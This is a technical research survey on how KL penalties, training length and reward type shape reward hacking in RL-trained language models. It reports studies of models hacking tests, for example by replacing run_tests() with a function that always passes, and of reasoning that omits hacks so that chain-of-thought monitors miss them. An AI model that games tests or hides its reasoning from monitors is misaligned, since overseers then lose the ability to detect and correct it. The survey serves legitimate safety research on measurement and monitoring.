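Even the share of passing attempts that are hacks can shift if experimenters pool it across tasks. Suppose a model passes an easy task 90% of the time and 1% of those passes are hacks, while it passes a hard task 2% of the time and half of those passes are hacks. Hacks then make up 2% of all passes. If training raises both pass rates to nearly 100% without changing the share of hacks on either task, hacks make up about 26% of all passes, because the hard task now contributes as many passes as the easy one.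 In Li and colleagues' environment, this effect alone raised the pooled share by up to 5.7 percentage points.

### How little a KL budget rules out

Some experimenters limit the KL distance itself, either by adjusting λ during training or by stopping at a chosen distance. Such a budget does cap how common any behavior can become. The cap follows from the chain rule for KL divergence, which Kwa and colleagues use in one of their proofs. If every response carries a label, the rule splits the KL distance into two parts: the divergence between the two policies' distributions of labels, and the average divergence that remains among responses with the same label. Let the label be "hack" or "not a hack". The second part can't be negative, so a policy that moves the hack rate from *p* to *q* must satisfy

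$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The table gives the smallest KL distance, in nats, at which a policy can reach each hack rate.

| New hack rate | From 0.1% | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 13.8 |

Ordinary KL budgets are rarely small enough to rule out a hack. Picking the best of 1,000 samples uses up to 5.9 nats, and a policy with that budget could raise a hack from 0.1% to about 90% of responses. Guaranteeing that the hack stays below 1% would require a budget of 0.014 nats. That would also prevent most useful learning, since raising a model's honest success rate from 30% to 60% takes at least 0.19 nats.

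The guarantee is even weaker when the KL distance is averaged over tasks. If a model hacked 0.1% of the time on 1% of its tasks, and after training it hacks every time on those tasks and behaves as before on the rest, its average KL distance is only 0.07 nats. KL per token can also mislead, because the KL distance of a response is the sum over its tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a KL distance of 10 nats.

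The cap is the highest rate of hacking possible at a given KL divergence, and most policies at that divergence will hack less. Their divergence may come instead from changes in wording or in their written reasoning.

### A penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in one experiment, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as ending the run early would have done. At a given KL distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty's strength, but a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two rewards, which is why Gao and colleagues left it out of their other runs.

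Gao and colleagues caution that they saw some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default settings for PPO. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of KL distance even when λ is zero. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

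If a penalty mainly acts like early stopping, a weak one should not prevent gold reward from falling in a long run. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues observed this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. They used Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO without some of its normalization, and set λ to 0.01. The gold reward peaked at a KL distance of about 100 nats and then declined. By the end, the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one 21% of the time, up from 16% before reinforcement learning. With λ at 0.001, the gold reward collapsed.

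Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained the same base model on the same task and used the same gold model to judge the results. They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 0.08, and their best run won 62% of comparisons, up from 18% before training. The two groups' other settings also differed, so λ may explain only part of the gap. Still, anyone who compared the two win rates without checking the penalty could easily attribute the gap to something else.

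Ono and colleagues' remedy is to reweight the responses the policy learns from. For each response, they calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of the response's advantage. Responses whose sign flips easily get less weight in the update, and those whose sign flips most easily get a negative weight. At λ = 0.01, this raised the final win rate from 21% to 60%, which is also higher than the plain run's peak. But at λ = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with this method too, so it did not remove the need for a penalty.

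### Rewards with extreme errors

A reward has heavy-tailed errors if the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty offers no protection in that case, because a policy can raise its average proxy reward by giving a tiny probability to responses with enormous errors.

For example, suppose the reference policy produces an error larger than *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses gains about 10 points of average reward or more, and its KL distance can be as low as 0.15 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million in 0.001% of its responses gains as much, with a KL distance as low as 0.0003 nats. Even larger and rarer errors can give the same gain at a still smaller KL distance, while nearly all of the policy's responses stay unchanged. If the probability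 of an error above *t* were e^(−*t*) instead, both policies would need a KL distance of about 10 nats.

The proof shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL distance would both grow without limit under a fixed λ, in which case true utility could still improve. They are more pessimistic about methods that adjust λ to hold the KL distance near a target. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, a policy held to a fixed KL distance gains more reward by making its rare hacks more extreme than by keeping its other responses good.

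A bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. The error in a pass/fail outcome reward can't exceed 1, although hacking can still be common, as in the example with λ = 0.1. A sum of step scores is bounded only if something limits the number of steps.

Light tails do not guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues' proof that utility keeps rising as the penalty weakens also assumes that errors are independent of true utility, and the result can fail without that assumption. In their example, errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, but only responses of middling quality have any error. A very high proxy reward is then easiest to reach with a middling response that has a large positive error, so strong optimization selects mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues think that a dependence between error and utility explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward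 fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

They also searched for token sequences that get extreme scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. A policy that used the best sequence from this search in 1% of its responses would be about 13 nats from the reference policy and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A better search might find worse errors.

### Penalties that charge more for rare behavior

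KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so even an enormous increase in a rare behavior costs relatively little. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for the chi-squared divergence instead:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation *c* on the reference policy's behavior. If each reward is measured in units of its standard deviation under that policy, they prove that

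$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the trained policy is guaranteed to achieve a higher true reward than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract λ√χ² from the reward during training.

If a hack is the only behavior that changes, √χ² equals (*q* − *p*)/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is linear in the new rate *q*. Each equal increase in hacking then adds the same amount to the penalty, so more hacking either always raises the penalized reward or never does. With an extra reward of Δ = 1 and a starting rate *p* of 0.01%, any λ above 0.01 keeps the hack at its starting rate. An honest skill with the same extra reward and a starting rate of 30% remains worth learning until λ reaches 0.46. If the two behaviors are considered separately, any λ between 0.01 and 0.46 would therefore allow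 the skill and block the hack.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment with language models, the choice of divergence mattered much less than having a penalty. With the best coefficient for each, the median gold reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. The reference policy scored 16.37, and policies trained without a penalty scored 9.16. This is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at the same KL distance, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared them at the end of training. An unpenalized run might have done much better had it stopped early.

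Their other experiments suggest that a KL penalty on single actions can miss harm that builds up over an agent's many actions. In one, a policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a proxy reward that emphasized cost. Each dose was only slightly lower than the reference policy's, but the differences added up to dangerous glucose levels. A KL penalty on single actions left the true reward at about −73,400, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. A KL penalty on how often the policy reached each combination of state and action improved it to −48,900, and a chi-squared penalty on the same frequencies improved it to −47,600.

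The two ways of applying a penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

### The same λ in different implementations

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that two runs with the same λ can restrain a hack very differently. Let *w* be the factor by which a response has become more likely since training began. If the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward, as PPO commonly does, the push back toward the reference policy is proportional to log *w*. The penalty that GRPO adds to its loss gives a push proportional to 1 − 1/*w*. For a response that has become 1,000 times as likely, log *w* is 6.9 and keeps growing if the response becomes more common, while 1 − 1/*w* is 0.999 and never exceeds 1.

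Liu and colleagues treat a whole response as a single choice. Under the same simplification, a run with GRPO's penalty settles where the hack's extra reward equals λ times the difference between the push on hacks and the push on honest responses:

$$\Delta = \lambda\left(\frac{1-p}{1-q} - \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

With Δ = 1, λ = 0.2 and a starting rate of 0.01%, the hack rate *q* is about 80%, compared with 1.5% under the standard penalty. The figures would differ in a real run, because GRPO applies its penalty token by token and normalizes the rewards, but the same λ clearly has different effects in the two algorithms.

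Some implementations of the KL penalty don't restrain the policy. If the log-ratio of the trained and reference policies serves directly as a loss on freshly sampled responses, its average gradient is zero, so it doesn't reduce the KL distance even though it estimates that distance correctly.

### A penalty that preserved hacking

The filter describes a fully optimized policy with a KL penalty. Actual training can produce a different policy, sometimes a better one, and a penalty then undoes the improvement. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. The task has 64 problems with 100 possible answers each, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each problem, the automatic checker accepts the correct answer and one designated wrong answer, called a leak. They varied the leak's universality, the share of problems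 on which the checker accepts that same wrong answer. Universality is 1/64 if every problem has its own leak and 1 if all problems share one.

Before reinforcement learning, the model gave the correct answer 44% of the time and had a hack fraction of 0.128. With a separate leak for each problem and no penalty, training cut the hack fraction to 0.025 and raised accuracy to 97%.

This happened because all the problems share the same weights. When the checker rejects a wrong answer on one problem, the update makes that answer less likely on the others too, including the one where the checker would accept it. If a leak works on only one problem, the checker rejects the leaked answer on the other 63. Li and colleagues confirmed this explanation by giving each problem its own copy of the network, after which universality no longer affected the hack fraction.

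Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its starting value, whereas it had fallen by 0.104 without the penalty. Final accuracy was 82% instead of 98%. The penalty held the model to the reference policy's mix of correct and wrong answers, which was worse than the mix training reached without it.

When a leak worked everywhere (universality of 1), so that exploiting it was never rejected, GRPO training raised the hack fraction by an average of 0.66. A KL penalty should help in this case by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy.

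The results depended on the learning rate, and at the two highest rates Li and colleagues tried with the Adam optimizer, training amplified even leaks that worked on a single problem. The model is also tiny, and it learned the leaks from planted examples rather than discovering them. Li and colleagues suggest that editing a test file resembles a universal leak, since it works on every task, while a gap in one task's tests resembles a narrow one. They have not tested this on language models. If the comparison holds, one penalty could reduce test-file editing but preserve the exploitation of gaps in individual tasks' tests within the same run.

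### Resetting the reference policy and penalizing the gradient

A fixed penalty ties the model to its starting point for the whole run. Ackermann and colleagues tested a version that resets the reference policy to the current model at regular intervals, by default every 200 updates. At the optimum, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(*r*/λ) again, so after *k* rounds

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

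That is also the optimum of a single run with coefficient λ/*k*. If only the optimum mattered, resetting the reference policy would be no better than choosing a smaller λ.

In practice, resetting the reference policy usually worked better. On the summarization task, resets raised the win rate from 62% to 78% for a 1B Pythia model and from 69% to 76% for a 2.8B one. Among Qwen models, the win rate rose from 54% to 70% at 0.5B but stayed at about 82% at 1.5B. No fixed λ that Ackermann and colleagues tried on the 1B Pythia model matched the resets. They also tried keeping the original reference policy and reducing the penalty to λ/*i* in round *i*, which has the same optimum as resets in each round. This did better than a fixed penalty but worse than resets.

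Resets gave a higher gold reward at the same KL distance from the initial model. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty could not improve gold reward at a given distance, but they varied only the strength of a fixed penalty. Two runs with the same optimum and similar proxy rewards can therefore differ in gold reward because they took different paths.

Ackermann and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the proxy reward. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change in the model's weights greatly changes the reward. Training for long enough between resets tends to settle in flatter regions, where they found the reward model to be more accurate. To seek such regions directly, they dropped the KL penalty and subtracted a multiple of the squared size of the gradient:

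$$J(\pi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\pi) \rVert^2$$

Here *J* is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of this gradient regularization. The algorithm estimates the effect of the new term by computing the gradient again after a tiny change in the weights. In one experiment, this lengthened the weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a minor increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

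On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, a 3B model trained with gradient regularization won 59% of comparisons, compared with 53% for a KL penalty, 49% for resets and 44% for no regularization. The gains were smaller for the 0.5B and 1.5B models.

An experiment on grade-school mathematics is more informative about rewards of different types. One reward came from fixed rules that checked the final answer, and the other from a small language model that was given the correct solution and graded the response's correctness from 1 to 5. Both added points for formatting. The table gives the true accuracy of a 1.5B-parameter model that started at 37.5%.

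| Regularization | Trained on the rule-based reward | Trained on the judge's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, training on the judge's reward left the 1.5B model almost unable to answer correctly. In the same experiment with a 0.5B model, Ackermann and colleagues saw the policy add excess brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the judge. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the 1.5B model but made almost no difference under the rule-based reward. For the 0.5B model, it lowered accuracy from 52% to 44% under the rule-based reward and raised it from 21% to 24% under the judge's reward.

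The apparent effect of the reward therefore depends heavily on the KL penalty. For the 1.5B model, the gap between the two rewards is 71 percentage points without the penalty and 17 with it. Neither is a process reward, since the training score graded correctness and not individual steps. But process rewards often rely on model judges too, and may need a penalty for the same reason.

The advantage of gradient regularization over the KL penalty is less certain in these mathematics runs because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either, they used a higher learning rate with gradient regularization, and the results for the 1.5B model come from single runs. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model produces discrete tokens. They warn that gradient regularization could favor a hack that lies in a flat region.

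### Recipes without a penalty

Lambert's examples of models trained without a KL penalty are GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. They say Kimi K2 kept the penalty for stability, so Kimi's developer seems to have dropped it between K2 and K3. Liu and colleagues report that the training method DAPO removed the penalty to improve performance with rule-based rewards, while another method, ProRL, kept it but periodically reset the reference policy.

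In runs without a KL penalty, the number of updates, the learning rate and the algorithm's limits on each update constrain optimization.

According to Ackermann and colleagues, researchers have moved away from the KL penalty mainly on tasks with rule-based rewards, and dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge. Anyone who follows common practice may therefore train on test results without a penalty and on judged steps with one. That difference alone could make the process-trained model look safer.

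## When a KL penalty hides misbehavior from monitors that read reasoning

When no exact rule identifies hacks, experimenters often use a second language model as a monitor. It reads the trained model's chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer, and flags attempts that mention cheating. The measured hack rate then depends on both how often the model hacks and how often it writes about its hacks. A training setting that changes the reasoning can therefore change the measured rate even if behavior stays the same.

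Monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch many hacks that are hard to spot from actions alone. While OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, compared two GPT-4o monitors on two hacks that had spread to nearly every training environment. The monitor that saw only actions and final outputs caught 60% of instances, while the one that also saw the reasoning caught 95%.

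### True rates and monitored rates

Let *h* be the true hack rate, *s* the share of hacks that the monitor flags (its recall) and *f* the share of honest attempts that it flags by mistake. The monitored rate is then

$$m = h\,s + (1-h)\,f$$

Two models with the same *h* can have very different monitored rates if *s* differs. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) produced an extreme case with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained three copies of the model with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions, most of which contained a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored it. The reward counted the cued answer as correct. Before this training, they fine-tuned one copy to acknowledge such cues and another to ignore them, and left the third unchanged.

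After reinforcement learning, all three copies followed the cues more than 99% of the time, but they differed greatly in how often their reasoning showed this.

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Hacks acknowledged in the reasoning | Unacknowledged hacks, before | Unacknowledged hacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| To acknowledge cues | 94% | 6% | 6% |
| None | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |

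The last two columns give shares of all responses. Counting only acknowledged hacks would have made the third copy look the safest after training, although it hacked as often as the others. The difference came from the earlier fine-tuning, since Turpin and colleagues used a small KL penalty (λ = 0.001) throughout.

### Identical runs with and without a penalty

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) noticed that a KL penalty could have a similar effect. They compared two training runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in λ. The hack rates were similar, but the model's reasoning matched its behavior much less often with λ at 0.02 than at zero.

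The three researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), followed up in June 2026 with *Preliminary investigation*. They trained models on programming problems in environments with known flaws, which they described in the prompt and asked the model not to exploit. They rewarded the model mainly for passing the tests, and the problems were so hard that it could solve fewer than 2% of them without exploiting the flaws. They trained Olmo 32B with three random seeds and Qwen-2.5-32B with one, and paired runs differed only in the KL penalty.

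The models learned to hack with and without the penalty. A language-model judge checked whether their reasoning matched their output, and counted the reasoning as unfaithful if, for example, it didn't mention a hack that the model then used. Olmo's reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. About 70% of Qwen's reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty, and nearly 100% with it. If almost all of these mismatches were unmentioned hacks, a monitor that read only Qwen's reasoning would have caught about 30% of its hacks without the penalty and almost none with it.

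Suppose that four models all hack in 40% of attempts. Two were trained on outcome rewards and two on process rewards, and one model in each pair was trained with a KL penalty. The monitor catches 90% of hacks by the models trained without a penalty and 30% of hacks by the models trained with one, and it wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts. The table shows the resulting monitored hack rates.

| | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
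|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 37% | 13% |
| Process reward | 37% | 13% |

The reward type makes no difference in either column. But an experimenter who trained on test results without a KL penalty and on judged steps with one would see only the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the process reward would seem to reduce hacking by almost two-thirds.

The formula for *m* can be solved for the true rate:

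$$h = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

This correction works only if the experimenter measures recall separately for each model. If the penalized model has a monitored rate of 13.2%, correcting with its actual recall of 30% gives the true rate of 40%. Using the 90% recall measured on the unpenalized model instead gives about 13%, so the correction doesn't remove the error.

In practice, a penalty may also affect the true rate of hacking. Golechha and colleagues found in their earlier experiments that Olmo 32B learned to hack sooner with a smaller λ. If two runs stop after the same number of updates, the penalized model may hack less often and mention fewer of its hacks. These two effects can't be separated using the monitored rate alone.

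### How the penalty may act on reasoning

UK AISI's proposed explanation is that the penalty acts as a small reward for reasoning that resembles the original model's. If *z* is the reasoning and *a* the final output, the log-ratio that the penalty averages splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi(z,a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z,a \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(a \mid x,z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x,z)}$$

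The first part penalizes unusual reasoning whatever the output is. Suppose the reference policy writes about hacking in 0.1% of attempts and the trained model does so every time. The reasoning then adds at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence, which reduces the reward by about 0.14 when λ is 0.02. This is small compared with the reward of 4 that UK AISI gave for passing the tests. But a model that can hack without first writing about it gets that reward either way, so the test reward doesn't offset the penalty for mentioning the hack. If the model could find the hack only by reasoning in writing, the test reward would favor that reasoning and could easily outweigh the penalty.

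Some of UK AISI's measurements fit this account. The KL penalty made up only about 2–3% of the total loss, and the reasoning of models that hacked without saying so had drifted much less from the reference policy than that of models that hacked openly.

However, the exact solution to the penalized objective sometimes favors open hacking over silent hacking. A silent hack adds less KL in the reasoning than an open one but more in the output, because the reference policy rarely hacks after ordinary reasoning. Suppose the reference policy writes about hacking in 0.1% of attempts and hacks in half of those, but hacks in only one in 10,000 of the rest. Its open hacks then outnumber its silent ones by about five to one. Both kinds earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps this ratio for every λ above zero.

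UK AISI's models may have moved toward silent hacking instead because of how the penalty was applied. UK AISI put it in the loss, as GRPO does, so each token was penalized only for its own departure from the reference policy. Reasoning tokens were therefore not penalized for making a later hack less likely under the reference policy. A penalty subtracted from the reward, as in PPO, can penalize them for this, so it might have a different effect, but UK AISI did not test that.

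Other causes probably contribute. Qwen's reasoning was often unfaithful even without a penalty, perhaps because its earlier training had taught it to write earnest attempts at such problems. A model could also memorize a few hacks that work everywhere and stop reasoning about them. Memorization alone does not explain the Olmo results, since Olmo had the same hacks available without the penalty and still wrote about them.

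### Changing which tokens the penalty covers

UK AISI also trained a model with the penalty on only the output tokens, not the reasoning tokens. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. The penalty on reasoning tokens therefore seems to cause much of the unfaithfulness, but something else must cause the rest.

A second remedy kept the full penalty and subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever the judge rated the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning became almost fully faithful, though the model still hacked. UK AISI is unsure whether this is safe, because a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more transparent.

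On tests of broader misalignment, the models that hacked openly also had a misalignment rate about three times as high as models with unfaithful reasoning, whether they were trained without a penalty or with both a penalty and the faithfulness reward. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons explicitly about hacking may absorb the misbehavior more deeply, while one that hacks without mentioning it may have memorized a trick. A penalized model could therefore look safer both to a monitor and on these tests while hacking just as often. Even if the difference on the tests is real, an experimenter could wrongly attribute it to the reward type.

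The researchers call their work preliminary. They tested few models, and their environments had three fixed hacks that were easy and worked on every problem. Harder hacks may require written reasoning, which would make them easier to monitor. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini almost always found known exploits in several test environments when UK AISI asked them to do so without reasoning.

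It is also unclear how common the problem is in production, because leading developers do not say publicly whether they use a KL penalty. Their models may reason more faithfully to begin with. UK AISI argues that a company claiming not to optimize the chain of thought should disclose any indirect pressure on it, including KL penalties.

### Process rewards that score the reasoning

A process reward can change reasoning much more directly than a KL penalty does. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind offer a way to predict when this is dangerous, which UK AISI summarizes and applies to its own results. They divide the total reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the chain of thought:

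$$R = R_{\text{out}} + R_{\text{cot}}$$

*R*_cot and *R*_out conflict if reasoning that scores well on *R*_cot cannot describe the computation needed to score well on *R*_out. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training on conflicting rewards makes reasoning obfuscated or unfaithful. For example, if tests reward a hack while a judge penalizes any step that plans one, a model can get both rewards by hacking without writing down the plan. UK AISI's reward for faithful reasoning did not conflict with the test reward, because a model could describe its hack and earn both. UK AISI treats the KL penalty as a hidden *R*_cot, which conflicts with the test reward when the original model's reasoning rarely mentions hacking.

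Baker and colleagues tested what happens when a reward penalizes stated plans to cheat. They trained one agent to pass software tests and another to pass the tests without triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read only its reasoning. Both agents could cheat in a way that a separate program could detect, so they could compare how often each agent cheated with how often the monitor flagged it.

The first agent hacked more and more as training continued, but it wrote about its hacks so openly that the monitor caught almost all of them. The second agent solved more tasks honestly and hacked less overall, but it still hacked at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. The reward on reasoning therefore did improve behavior, but judging by the monitor alone would have greatly overstated the improvement.

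The result also depended on how long training lasted. Early on, the agent trained against the monitor solved more tasks honestly and hacked no more than the other agent. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of undetected hacking began to rise quickly. An experimenter who stopped before then could have concluded that rewarding good reasoning had no downside.

Baker and colleagues call this use of a monitor a form of process-based supervision. They argue that it complicates the usual view that process rewards make models easier to understand, and they recommend leaving the chain of thought mostly free of such pressure. The monitor in their experiment had access only to the reasoning, so the result does not show that every process reward hides hacking. A judge with access to the actions as well could penalize the hack itself.

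Developers can also put pressure on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses how Anthropic mistakenly exposed about 8% of chains of thought to its reward function. A run that developers call outcome-based may therefore have included some reward for the reasoning. Redwood Research warns that such errors can lead to misleading chains of thought that make deliberate misbehavior look unintentional.

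### Monitoring under outcome rewards

A reward based only on a model's output can still change its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize to writing safe-looking reasoning. Also, because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

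Recall can also improve under an outcome reward. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models with rewards only for correct answers and format. They scored how well a monitor could use the reasoning to tell when a hint or other intervention had influenced an answer. The score, which Guan, Wang and colleagues had used in *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiplies the monitor's recall by the share of negative cases it leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

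With mathematics training, the score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 updates, then fell by 0.04 from that peak over the next 500. With instruction-following training, it rose by 0.17 early on and by another 0.03 later. Xiong and colleagues also found that better task performance did not reliably make a model easier to monitor. Two outcome-trained models with the same KL penalty and true hack rate can therefore differ in how much misbehavior a monitor detects, because of their training data or the number of updates.

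## Training length and compute

Without a KL penalty, how far a model moves from its starting point depends largely on how long it trains. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, the number of updates plays exactly the same role as 1/λ.

### The number of updates as an inverse penalty

In this idealization, each update multiplies the probability of every response by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to one:

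$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\eta\, r(x,y)\right)$$

The constant η is the size of an update. Because the factors multiply, *t* updates from the initial policy π₀ give

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\eta t\, r(x,y)\right)$$

This is the exact solution to the penalized objective, with ηt in place of 1/λ. With η = 0.05, 100 updates produce the same policy as a penalty of λ = 0.2, and 200 updates produce the same policy as λ = 0.1. In the earlier example, a hack starts at 0.01% of attempts and earns 1 more unit of reward than an honest response. It makes up about 1.5% of attempts after 100 updates and about 69% after 200.

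The log-odds of hacking rise by 0.05 at every update, so the hack rate follows an S-shaped curve. It passes 1% at update 92, 50% at update 184 and 99% at update 276.

A KL penalty bends this curve. Suppose each update now maximizes the penalized reward, minus a cost for moving away from the current policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

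If training starts at the reference policy, solving for each update in turn gives

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\left[1 - (1+\eta\lambda)^{-t}\right]\right)$$

Early in the run the exponent is close to η*t* times the reward, as if there were no penalty. Much later it levels off at *r*/λ. The change happens around update 1/(ηλ). The table shows the hack rate in the same example.

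| Updates | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 69% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 400 | over 99.99% | 36% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 67% | 1.5% |

Neither the penalty strength nor the training length is informative without the other. At λ = 0.1, the model hacks in 5% of attempts at update 200 but eventually in 69%. Training ten times longer makes little difference at λ = 0.2, but without a penalty it turns a model that seldom hacks into one that almost always does.

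### Where real training departs from the formula

An exact update changes the probability of every possible response, whereas a real algorithm learns only from the responses it samples. In a run of 200 updates with 256 responses each (51,200 in all), a hack with a probability of one in a million has about a 5% chance of appearing even once, unless training on other behavior makes it more likely. Under the formula, which assumes exact updates, the same hack reaches a probability of 50% by update 276.

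Sampling also slows the growth of hacks that do appear. Let *q* be the hack rate and Δ the extra reward for hacking, and suppose a single adjustable number in the model sets the log-odds of hacking. An exact update raises those log-odds by ηΔ. Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward raises them by only

$$\eta\,\Delta\, q(1-q)$$

because a behavior contributes to the gradient only as often as the model shows it. Making the hack a hundred times rarer at the start then delays it by a factor of about a hundred. Under exact updates, the delay is only 50%. The curve is also far more abrupt. A hack that starts at 0.01% spends about 99% of its time on the way to 50% at rates below 1%, compared with half of that time under exact updates.

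GRPO gives rare successes more weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If only one of 16 responses passes, and it passes by hacking, its advantage is about 3.9. In a group of 64, it would be about 7.9. If all the other responses pass honestly, every advantage is zero and the hack isn't reinforced. A hack therefore spreads fastest on problems the model can't yet solve, and a model that learns the honest solution first may never learn the hack. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer" and examines how it depends on the model's state before reinforcement learning begins.

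In language models, the pace of learning also depends on the weights shared between problems, the limits on each update, and the optimizer's rescaling of gradients. Even so, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in 8 language models trained with 7 algorithms, one component of the weight change accounted for over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance and grew linearly throughout training. Extrapolating this component from an early stretch of the run preserved more than 96% of the final performance. Hack rates may be less predictable, since the paper measured reasoning, and a steady change in the weights can produce an unsteady change in behavior.

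### Hack rates over the course of training

*Steering RL Training* provides an unusually clean measured curve. The paper reports training Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The environment checked each solution by calling run_tests(), but a flaw let the model's code replace that function with one that always passed. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the flaw. A response counted as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

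Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. In every run with the flaw and no countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 updates. When training ended after 200 updates, the model hacked in 79% of evaluations. In another 14%, it replaced the tests but also solved the problem. A model trained for the same length without the flaw hacked in about 0%.

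The combined rate of hacks and attempts rose from 0.09% to 93% in 200 updates, an increase of about 9.6 in log-odds. That averages 0.048 per update, close to the 0.05 in the idealized example, though the rise may not have been steady. An experimenter who had stopped at update 50 would probably have reported that the model was safe.

In the same study, the researchers removed every detected hack from the updates. Even with a perfect detector, the hack rate rose slowly to 0.9%, because correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data and became more common. The runs lasted 200 updates, so it is unclear whether the rate would have ended much higher in a longer run.

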